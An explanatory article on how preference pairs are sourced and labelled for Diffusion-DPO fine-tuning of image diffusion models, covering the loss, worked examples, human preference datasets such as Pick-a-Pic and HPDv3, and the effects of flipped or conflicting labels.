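# Choosing preference pairs for training image diffusion models with DPO: human labels, reward-model labels and self-generated images

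## What a preference pair does in diffusion training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two outputs for that prompt, and a label marking the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO, where a preference pair consists of a preferred image and a rejected image. In this stage, the generator learns what makes a picture good only from these pairs, so it matters a good deal which images are paired and who or what judges them.

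### Learning to predict noise

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, steered by a written prompt. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, explain the principle in a sentence: training corrupts real images on purpose, and the network learns to undo the corruption. The training code takes a clean image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

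$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture. The image is almost intact at low $t$ and almost all noise at the highest $t$. The network receives the mixture, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ of the noise. Its loss is the squared distance between this estimate and the actual noise. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The Stable Diffusion models do all this on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, which takes much less computation.

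A network trained this way imitates captioned images from the web, both good and bad. It may draw the wrong number of objects or produce blurry, unattractive images, because the noise-prediction loss does not specifically penalise these faults. Preference training is a later stage meant to correct them.

### From comparisons to an implicit reward

DPO rests on a model of choice from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every image a hidden score $r$ for a given prompt, and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge picks one over the other:

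$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every image's score leaves these percentages unchanged, because they depend only on the gap. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, object that a single score per image cannot represent a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Data pooled from many judges may well contain such cycles, in which case DPO can at best fit the closest ranking.

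Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses these scores in two stages. Engineers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts the score from human comparisons. They then train the generator to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, scaled by a coefficient $\beta$.

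Rafailov and colleagues observed that this second stage has an exact solution on paper, and that one can read the solution backwards. If a generator $p_\theta$ is already the best one for some reward, then that reward must be

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, which both images in a pair share, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap and never has to be computed. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which is high when the policy has become more likely than the reference model to produce the image. Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model.

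The coefficient $\beta$ remains after the rewriting and still controls how closely the policy is held to the reference model. According to the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a small $\beta$ means the policy can move far from the reference, at some risk to variety and stability, while a large $\beta$ keeps it close but improves it less.

### The loss, term by term

A diffusion model has no cheap way to compute how likely it is to produce a given image, so Diffusion-DPO approximates the log-ratio above by how far the policy's denoising error falls below the reference model's at a random timestep. Later papers restate the resulting loss in nearly identical form. For one image at one timestep, take the policy's squared error minus the reference model's:

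$$\Delta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

With $x^w$ the preferred image, $x^l$ the rejected one, and $B$ a constant that absorbs $\beta$ and the number of timesteps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-B\,\big[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)\big]\Big)$$

A negative $\Delta(x^w)$ means that the policy removes noise from the preferred image better than the reference model does. A positive $\Delta(x^l)$ means that it does worse than the reference model on the rejected image. Either change makes the bracket more negative, and the minus sign in front turns this into a larger margin, which is the number inside $\sigma$. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into the probability the policy assigns to the labelled order. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls as the probability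 rises. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) explains that denoising improves for the winner and worsens for the loser, which shifts the model toward images like the winner.

Subtracting the reference model's error keeps the policy close to the reference model and also corrects for some images being easier to denoise than others. An empty blue sky would have a lower raw error than a crowded street, whichever image was labelled as preferred. The subtraction removes that advantage, leaving only what training has changed.

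The same structure applies to newer generators trained with flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity from noise toward the image. In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive one loss for both diffusion and flow matching, in which only the prediction target differs. They also note that the weighting by timestep is constant in practice, so a single number $B$ is enough here.

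Diffusion-DPO makes its noisy images by adding noise to two finished pictures, so training doesn't require any information about how the pictures were made. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) contrasts this with D3PO, a closely related method that takes its noisy images from the model's own generation process. Most of the variety in pair sources depends on Diffusion-DPO accepting any two pictures for a prompt, including photographs.

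### One pair in numbers

Set $B = 2000$, close to the value of about 2500 that Li, Xu and colleagues give as an example from practice. Suppose that at some timestep the policy's error on the preferred image is 0.0004 lower than the reference model's, and its error on the rejected image 0.0001 higher. Then:

- margin: $-2000 \times (-0.0004 - 0.0001) = 1.0$
- probability of the labelled order: $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$
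- loss: $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$
- gradient weight: $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$

The gradient weight determines how strongly this pair still changes the network. At the first training step, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair has margin 0, probability 0.5, loss 0.69 and weight 0.5. If the policy ordered our pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −1.0, the weight would be 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure as binary classification, where the classifier's error on each pair, one minus the probability, sets the size of the correction.

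The weight also falls quickly. With this constant, a gap of 0.0025 between the two relative errors gives a margin of 5 and a weight below 0.01, so a pair can almost stop contributing to training after a very small change in the network. Li, Xu and colleagues consider this a flaw because they think image models need long, steady refinement. They replace the weight with one that declines linearly and never quite reaches zero. The constant also multiplies the gradient, so the pair above enters the update with a factor of $2000 \times 0.27 \approx 540$, and existing methods use learning rates as small as $10^{-8}$ to keep training stable.

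The usual convention stores each pair as a winner and a loser and sets the label to 1, so the loss treats a unanimous pair the same as one that split the judges six to four. With this label, the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart, however large the gap between them. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* also allows a soft label in the Bradley–Terry loss, such as 0.7 when seven of ten judges chose the first image. The push would then vanish at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 0.7.

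The same label is also used at every noise level. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) split the timesteps into ten intervals and measured the size of the implicit reward on 500 random pairs in each. The size varied greatly between intervals. It was small in the early, noisy steps of generation, when earlier work had found that a picture's overall structure forms, and this makes preferences harder to learn at that stage.

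### What the margin leaves open

Reading the loss term by term can mislead, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two relative errors. If the relative error is +0.0005 on the preferred image and +0.0010 on the rejected one, the policy has become worse at denoising both, but the margin is again 1.0 and the loss again 0.31.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, saw this happen. In their Diffusion-DPO run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, both relative errors tended to rise over training while the margin went on widening, and the quality of the images could deteriorate. A first-order calculation explains how. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the error on the preferred and the rejected image. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the one error and raises the other changes the preferred image's error by

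$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

This is positive whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected image's gradient is larger. Pushing the rejected image away then pushes the preferred one away too. Fu and colleagues scale down the rejected image's gradient in such cases.

Training can also fail when the labels are correct. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, built a toy dataset of points in eight clusters, labelled half of the clusters good and half bad, and trained a tiny diffusion model on random good-bad pairs. The model's output deviated from the ideal distribution, and with long training the model overfitted and collapsed onto part of that distribution. Real pairs are harder to learn from, so a disappointing result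 does not by itself prove that a dataset's labels were wrong.

### Who made the images, and who ordered them

The loss takes two images and their preference order, but it doesn't specify where the images or the order come from. In the original method of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both outputs and people label them. They acknowledge that practitioners would rather reuse a public dataset. If the model that generated that dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune their reference model on the preferred outputs to bring it closer to the data.

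Off-policy pairs contain images from other or older models, while on-policy pairs contain images from the current policy. On-policy pairs become off-policy after enough updates, because the policy no longer makes images like those in the pairs. This difference between the images in the pairs and those the policy now produces is called distribution shift. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a reward can be learned from pairs that don't come from the reference model, but pairs from models close to the policy make the reward more reliable in the region where the policy will rely on it. Li, Wu and colleagues favour off-policy pairs for large-scale training because the generator doesn't have to run during training, though they add that such methods then depend on the quality of the dataset.

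The order can come from people, from a model, or from the way someone built the pair. People labelled the pairs in Pick-a-Pic, the public dataset that most of these papers train on. A label from a model is called a pseudo-label. For their dataset Syn-Pic, Karthik and colleagues generated images with four text-to-image models and ranked them with five reward models. The *ViPO* dataset uses newer generators, with vision-language models (which take both images and text as input) as filters and labellers. Hu and colleagues draw both images from the previous version of the policy and use a preference oracle, meaning any judge that can order two images, to pick the winner. If someone instead builds a pair from a good photograph and a deliberately damaged copy, the order is known in advance and no judge has to look at the images.

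| Who made the images | People order them | A model orders them | The construction fixes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other or older models | Pick-a-Pic | Syn-Pic (Karthik and colleagues); *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues); old images with new labels from a reward model | |
| The policy, or a recent copy of it | Labellers compare the policy's fresh samples; the original DPO recipe for text | Previous policy's samples and an oracle (Hu and colleagues); online DPO, with new pairs at every step | |
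| A trusted source for the preferred image | | | Trusted image against the policy's own output (self-play); photograph against a damaged copy |

A dataset can combine human and AI labels. *DeDPO* (2026) starts with a small set of human-labeled pairs and a larger unlabeled set, which it labels using AI feedback. Because the AI labels will sometimes be wrong, it corrects the loss for the bias they introduce.

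Changing the image source changes which images the policy is pushed toward and away from, and changing the labeler changes which mistakes the labels contain. Many published comparisons change both. For instance, Syn-Pic keeps Pick-a-Pic's prompts but replaces both its images and its human judges, so either change could explain an improvement in a model trained on Syn-Pic.

### Baselines, win rates and test models

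The natural baseline for any set of pairs is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on the preferred images alone with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. Li, Xu and colleagues show that the Diffusion-DPO gradient is the SFT gradient on the preferred image minus the SFT gradient on the rejected one, with the difference multiplied by the weight described above. They trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and scored the outputs with PickScore, a network that predicts which image people would choose. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 started at 0.2075, and SFT raised its score slightly more than Diffusion-DPO did, to 0.2137 against 0.2119. For the stronger SDXL, SFT lowered the score from 0.2229 to 0.2171, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.2271. Many pictures in that dataset come from models weaker than SDXL. Imitating them makes a good model worse, but a comparison between two mediocre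 pictures can still carry information about what makes one picture better than another.

Papers usually report such results as a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's image beats another's, with 50% being a draw. The opponent is often the original base model, and the judge may be a person or a reward model. Jiang and colleagues use win rate as their main measure because they consider it more robust than raw reward scores. It still depends heavily on the judge. When Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the trained model beat the base model in 80% of comparisons judged by PickScore and 61% judged by CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches its text. The number of prompts also matters. Common test sets have from about 400 to 1,632 prompts, and with 400 prompts and one image for each, chance alone moves a win rate near 50% by about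 2.5 points in either direction.

Four base models recur, all of them from the Stable Diffusion family:

- **SD1.5** (Stable Diffusion 1.5) is the oldest and smallest. It is cheap to train and often distorts objects or ignores parts of a complex prompt, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.
- **SDXL** is a larger model with the same general type of network, a U-Net, and works at 1024 × 1024 pixels.
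- **SD3-Medium** has 2 billion parameters, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, and uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching. Karthik and colleagues note that it had already been through DPO on 3 million human preferences, so any gain from new pairs comes on top of that.
- **SD3.5-Medium** is its successor, and one of the models that Li, Wu and colleagues use to test *ViPO*.

Published studies still rely mostly on SD1.5 and SDXL, despite the models' age. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026) evaluates on these two, with Diffusion-DPO as a baseline. Using the same models makes results easier to compare across years, but much of what researchers know about pair sources therefore comes from models whose own images are often worse than those in the newer datasets.

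## Pairs labelled by people

Pick-a-Pic, the usual training set for Diffusion-DPO, is a log of people making pictures on a website. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built it with support from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Companies that run image generators already had large records of their users' preferences, but outside researchers had almost nothing comparable.

### How users produced Pick-a-Pic

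A user of the web application types a prompt, receives two images, and picks the better one or declares a tie. After a choice, the application replaces the rejected image with a new one and keeps the preferred one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. In pilot runs, Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images at once, and two images without a tie button. Users were more engaged and raters agreed more with two images and a tie button.

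Suppose someone asks for a "giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city", one of the real prompts, and prefers image A to B, then A to C, then D to A. This adds three pairs to the log. A is preferred in two and rejected in the third, and Diffusion-DPO treats the three as unrelated examples. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) object that one noisy comparison can therefore train the model away from an image that is good compared with others for the same prompt. They instead gather all the images for a prompt into a single list.

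The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of SD1.5) and variants of SDXL. The application also varied the classifier-free guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers generation. The comparisons for the test prompts alone cover 45 combinations of model and scale. Users usually preferred Dreamlike to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SDXL at a scale of 9 to the same model at a scale of 3. Larger scales tend to give more vivid images, so a policy trained on these labels probably learns partly to produce more vivid images.

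Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Everyone had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and agree to the publication of their prompts and choices. A list of banned phrases blocked many sexual or otherwise harmful prompts. The team watched the activity logs and banned people who made explicit images, ran several copies of the application at once, or judged images too quickly to have looked at them. They also capped each person at 1,000 interactions, but raised the cap from time to time. Before release, they removed the banned users' data and searched the prompts again for the listed phrases. They acknowledge that some explicit material and careless judgments remained.

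### Reconciling the counts

Papers give different sizes for Pick-a-Pic because it has two releases and because some papers leave out the ties.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 37,523 | 58,960 |
| All pairs | 583,747 | 959,040 |
| Pairs with a winner | 511,840 | 851,293 |
| Ties | 71,907 | 107,747 |
| Different images | 623,694 | 928,068 |
| Pairs per prompt, ties included | 15.6 | 16.3 |

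The total for version 2 comes from the dataset comparison by Li, Wu and colleagues, and the 851,293 comes from *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on generators that need only a few denoising steps. The two figures differ by the number of ties. According to the original paper, the application had logged 968,965 rankings by the time of writing, before any filtering. According to a footnote in that paper, the new release has more than a million examples, which is above the count that Li, Wu and colleagues use.

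Ties make up about 12% of version 1 and 11% of version 2. The standard Diffusion-DPO loss requires a winner in each pair, so training normally excludes ties. Ties can still be used to train a reward model. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore to give both images in a tied pair a probability of one half.

Because the winner stays on the screen for the next comparison, the dataset has roughly one image per pair instead of two. Version 2 has on average 14.4 decided pairs for each prompt, so the subjects of its 851,293 pairs are much less varied than they would be if each pair had its own prompt. In the runs of Li, Wu and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO took about 8,000 steps of 512 pairs to converge when training SD1.5. That is 4.1 million draws from the dataset, so the average prompt comes up about 70 times.

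Some prompts are also used far more than average. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) counted the images per prompt in several human preference datasets and found that some, including Pick-a-Pic, often have more than 100 for one prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they weighted each pair in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs, to avoid overfitting to a few prompts. The usual Diffusion-DPO loss has no such weight, so a user who made many pairs from one prompt can influence training more than dozens of people who each tried a prompt once.

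### Results of training on Pick-a-Pic

Recent papers have retested the released Diffusion-DPO models, showing how training on the same dataset affected two base models. Wang and colleagues generated five images per prompt on PartiPrompts, a public set of 1,632 English prompts, and averaged the scores of several networks. Of these, ImageReward and HPSv2 are reward models trained on other human comparisons, and the aesthetic predictor rates only visual appeal. Li, Wu and colleagues ran GenEval, which automatically tests whether an image matches the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt.

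| Measure | SD1.5 | SD1.5 after Diffusion-DPO | SDXL | SDXL after Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (× 100) | 21.24 | 21.50 | 22.43 | 22.69 |
| HPSv2 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.45 | 5.81 | 5.82 |
| ImageReward | 0.165 | 0.354 | 0.776 | 1.066 |
| GenEval (%) | 42.3 | 43.0 | 55.6 | 58.0 |

Every number rises. The gain in PickScore is the least surprising, since PickScore was trained on the same users' choices, but ImageReward was trained on other people's judgments and also rises. The models improve much less at following the prompt exactly. On GenEval, SD1.5 counts objects slightly better after training (38.8% against 37.8%) but gets worse at putting the right colour on the right object (3.8% against 4.6%). SDXL gains more, mainly in drawing two requested objects together (from 75% to 83%), but its score for colours falls from 90% to 85%.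 On DPG-Bench, a test with long and detailed prompts, neither model's score changes by as much as half a point.

SFT is harder for Diffusion-DPO to beat than the original SD1.5. Kang and colleagues compared SFT and Diffusion-DPO models with SD1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and averaged the win rates from five automatic judges. The released Diffusion-DPO model won 67.1% of the time and their retrained version 69.4%, but SFT on the same dataset reached 76.8%. SFT also led by about seven points on PartiPrompts and on the HPDv2 prompts. On all three prompt sets, the retrained Diffusion-DPO model did better than SFT on PickScore and CLIP, and SFT did better on the other three judges. The PickScore lead is not robust, since Li, Xu and colleagues found SFT slightly ahead on that score.

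A likely reason is that many Pick-a-Pic images are better than those SD1.5 can make, so the model gains a lot just by copying the preferred ones. SDXL, the stronger model, gets worse from the same copying, so the comparisons seem to matter more for it.

It is harder to tell whether Pick-a-Pic v2 would improve SD3.5-Medium. Li, Wu and colleagues trained SD1.5 and SDXL on that dataset, but they trained SD3.5-Medium only on their own *ViPO* pairs, so its gains are not evidence about Pick-a-Pic. SD3.5-Medium scores 69% on GenEval before that training, while SDXL reaches 58% after training on Pick-a-Pic. In most Pick-a-Pic pairs, both images probably follow the prompt less well than SD3.5-Medium's own images would.

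### Other human datasets

Three other collections of human comparisons appear often in this literature. They were built mainly to train reward models, but their pairs have the same form, so Diffusion-DPO could use any of them.

| Dataset | Choices | Prompts | Who judges | Who made the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 959,040 | 58,960 | The person who wrote the prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike, SDXL variants |
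| ImageRewardDB | 136,892 | 8,878 | Annotators with written criteria | Stable Diffusion users |
| HPDv2 | 798,000 | 103,700 | Annotators | Stable Diffusion 2.0, CogView2, DALL-E 2 and others |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | 202,274 | 9 to 19 annotators for most new pairs | 16 models from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to FLUX.1-dev, and photographs |

ImageRewardDB is the smallest of these datasets. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate and rank images. Ranking produces many pairs from few images, since ordering five images yields ten comparisons. The prompts and images come from DiffusionDB, a public archive of what people made with Stable Diffusion. Xu and colleagues call their annotators experts, but Kirstain and colleagues describe them as crowd workers who needed fixed criteria because they had no wishes of their own for the images.

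Users of image generators often type strings of artist names and style tags, so the HPDv2 team used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences before anyone judged the images. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) gives an example in which a prompt for the goddess Isis, with two painters' names and several style tags, becomes a one-line description of a regal Isis. Cleaner prompts make it easier for annotators to judge whether an image fits, but they also discard some of what the user asked for. In HPDv2, the two images in a pair always come from different models.

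Sources disagree about HPDv2's labelling and size. According to the HPDv2 paper, one annotator judged each pair, but Ma and colleagues list ten people per image. Li, Wu and colleagues count 645,090 pairs rather than 798,000, though the lower figure may cover only the training portion.

HPDv3 is the most expensive of the four. Ma and colleagues kept the HPDv2 images and added output from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They also added 57,759 photographs chosen for their aesthetic quality, whose captions served as prompts for further images. Annotators qualified by agreeing with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95% were used to train the HPSv3 reward model. Another 331,955 images come from Midjourney, a commercial generator that offers four images per prompt,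 and their only label is which image the user chose.

Average agreement among annotators is 76.5% in HPDv3 and 59.9% in HPDv2. Better annotators may explain some of the difference, but HPDv3's pairs are also easier to judge. Annotators are more likely to agree when comparing a selected photograph with the output of a 2022 model than when comparing two images from good generators.

Image sizes range from 512 to 768 pixels in Pick-a-Pic, 480 to 640 in HPDv2 and 256 to 1,024 in HPDv3. Although HPDv3 also includes newer generators, about two-fifths of its images come from HPDv2 or from models of that generation or older, based on the image counts that Ma and colleagues published.

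To see how much the choice of dataset matters, Ma and colleagues trained the same reward model separately on three of the collections and tested each version on the held-out pairs from all three.

| Trained on | Accuracy on ImageRewardDB | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

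Each version does best on its own dataset. Dataset size cannot explain this, because the version trained on ImageRewardDB does best on that dataset's pairs despite having the fewest comparisons. The labels came from people in different settings looking at different pictures, and they carry over only partly from one dataset to another. The experiment tested reward models, but a policy trained with Diffusion-DPO on one of these datasets would presumably also learn preferences specific to that dataset.

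### Arguments for and against human pairs

The main argument for human pairs is that the labels come directly from people's judgments, so the policy cannot pick up the quirks of a reward model. Pick-a-Pic has the further advantage that the judge is the person who wanted the picture. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict users' choices on the test pairs. These outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, with half credit when only the user or only the predictor called a tie. Kirstain et al. attribute the modest score to outsiders not knowing what the user had in mind but only partly wrote down. Careless clicks by users could also explain it, since nobody can predict them.

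The other large advantage is that the pairs are public. When two groups train on the same pairs, a difference in their results can't come from the data. Li, Wu and colleagues changed only the Diffusion-DPO loss, kept Pick-a-Pic v2, and raised SD1.5's GenEval score from 43.0% to 49.9%, so the weak GenEval results above are partly due to the loss. Other researchers can also use the logs in ways their makers did not plan for. Pick-a-Pic v1 includes anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses to fit a separate reward to the choices of each of the 631 users with the most pairs.

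The most common objection to human labels is their cost. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) calls the collection of pairs slow and laborious. In the two sample records that Ma and colleagues print for HPDv3, annotators took 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on average to answer. If the faster pace is typical, nine answers for each of the 652,000 newly annotated pairs used in training would take more than 9,000 hours, not counting the pairs that failed the confidence test. Pick-a-Pic avoided most of this by giving people a tool they wanted to use, but a team can't easily repeat that for every new model. Having people label fresh samples from the current policy means paying them again at each round, so many later datasets use machine labels.

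Wu and colleagues also doubt that every pair is useful. They argue that a model learns little from two good pictures, because both are acceptable, and little from two bad ones, because neither is a good target. SDXL's improvement on Pick-a-Pic shows that this is not true in general. But labelling such pairs does waste some human effort, and they become more common as base models improve.

The age of the images is a more serious problem because it gets worse each year. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, the HPSv3 reward model gives Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average score of −0.2, SDXL 8.2 and FLUX.1-dev 10.4. Pick-a-Pic's oldest generator is Stable Diffusion 2.1, only one minor version newer than 2.0. Even the largest images in the dataset are smaller than SDXL's, so training SDXL on them can do little to improve its fine detail.

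Each pair also has a single label, with no reason given. A user may have chosen an image for its lighting even though it shows two dogs when the prompt asked for three, and Diffusion-DPO will reward the wrong number of dogs along with the lighting. Li, Wu and colleagues found that five automatic scorers agree on the winner in only 21% of Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs. PickScore seems to have learned this mix of criteria. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often picks a more attractive image than CLIP does, and that this image sometimes follows the prompt less closely.

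The people who made these labels are a narrow group. Pick-a-Pic's users came from social media in early 2023, when making pictures with AI was still a hobby for enthusiasts, and the dataset paper gives no ages, countries or occupations. The training set of version 1 comes from 4,375 of them, who labelled an average of 133 pairs each. HPDv3 has better records of its annotators, 89% of whom are between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues count this as a strength, because such people know current fashions. But it is a bias if the model is meant to serve everyone, and adding more pairs from the same sort of people will not remove it.

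## Wrong and conflicting labels

In papers on preference training, "noise" can mean almost any label that makes a model worse, including careless clicks, near-random choices, differences of taste, and labels on pairs where each image is better in a different respect. These problems need different remedies, but several popular corrections treat them all the same way.

### Slips, near-ties, disagreements and conflicts

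A slip is a label that the annotator would change on a second look. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a Pick-a-Pic pair for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water" in which they consider the rejected image obviously better. They attribute such labels to laziness or a misunderstanding of the task.

In a near-tie, the two images are about equally good and the label is close to a coin toss. Pick-a-Pic's tie button catches some of these pairs. In the rest, a win for the lower-scoring image isn't really an error, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this will happen 45% of the time when the score gap is 0.2. Such wins are also very hard to tell from labelling mistakes. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove a limit on this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose someone knows the true score gap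 $d$ exactly, has a single label, and thinks it equally likely that the label was flipped or not flipped. The best possible test for a flip is then wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 45% for a gap of 0.2 and 5% for a gap of 3, so only flips on clear-cut pairs can be found reliably.

People sometimes disagree about which image is better. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people of different ages and genders a Pick-a-Pic pair for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven preferred the right, which the original user had also chosen. The vote doesn't make that user's label wrong, since other people often can't tell what the author of a prompt had in mind.

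In a conflicting pair, the preferred image is better in one respect and worse in another, so training on even an accurate label can reinforce a flaw. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats the overall score as a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. If the preferred image is ahead by 1.5 on beauty and behind by 0.5 on faithfulness, the total gap is 1.0, so 73% of judges would choose it. Diffusion-DPO then rewards the image's lower faithfulness along with its beauty.

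### What the 20.79% figure measures

Li, Wu and colleagues found that five scorers (PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, an aesthetic predictor and CLIP) all agreed on 20.79% of Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs. Jang and colleagues kept only the pairs where the human label and four of these scorers, all except ImageReward, did not conflict, which left about 18%.

The 20.79% figure doesn't involve the human labels and would stay the same if someone reversed every one of them, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of the labels are unreliable. The scorers also measure different things by design, from visual appeal to the match with the prompt, so they will often disagree about a pair that a person would find easy to judge.

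The scorers also make mistakes, so they can disagree even when a pair involves no conflict between qualities. Five scorers judging the same quality, each right 73% of the time and making independent mistakes, would all agree on about 21% of pairs. For comparison, five coin tosses would all match 6% of the time. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct either, because several of the scorers are built on CLIP and can share its weaknesses. The measurement does support the narrower claim that few Pick-a-Pic pairs have a winner that is ahead on every available score.

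### How a flip changes the loss

The effect of plain label errors is easier to calculate. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers image A to image B, and suppose that each label is then reversed with probability $e$, whatever the pair. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. A policy that fits the labels perfectly learns a probability of 0.74, so its margin, the log-odds, falls from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

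Flipped labels weaken the preference between two images but do not reverse it as long as $e$ is below one half. Clear preferences weaken the most. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin drops from 4.60 to 1.35 for a pair on which 99% of judges agree, and from 0.41 to 0.24 for one that splits them 60 to 40. No pair can have a fitted margin above 1.39 at this rate, because at least a fifth of its labels will favor the other image.

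Flipping the label of the worked pair from the first section turns its margin from 1.0 to −1.0 and raises its gradient weight from 0.27 to 0.73. The wrong label therefore changes the network 2.7 times as strongly as the right one did, in the opposite direction. At a margin of 3 the ratio is 20. The loss weights a mislabeled pair the same way as a pair the policy has yet to learn. In the example with 26% contrary labels, the gradients from the two sets of labels cancel at the fitted probability of 0.74, where $0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.26 \times 0.74$.

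This calculation assumes many labels for similar pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, most pairs have only one label, and training goes through the dataset several times, so a large network may also memorise individual wrong labels.

### Two experiments on SD1.5 and SDXL

Zhang and colleagues reversed a random subset of the Pick-a-Pic v2 labels and trained with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The table gives the average ImageReward score on 500 validation prompts and the share of Diffusion-DPO's original gain that remained.

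| Labels reversed | SD1.5 | Gain left | SDXL | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | −0.15 | | 0.51 | |
| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, SD1.5's score turns negative, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a total deterioration. But the base model scores lower still, so even these labels were better than no preference training. For pairs that are not very one-sided, a flip rate of $e$ multiplies the learned margin by about $1-2e$, which leaves 80%, 60% and 40% of it at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. SDXL's gains in ImageReward follow this pattern quite well, and SD1.5's follow it somewhat less closely. ImageReward need not rise in proportion to the margin, so the match may be partly luck.

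The reversed labels also added to any errors already in the dataset. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 20% would bring the total to 26%, since a few of the reversals would correct labels that were already wrong.

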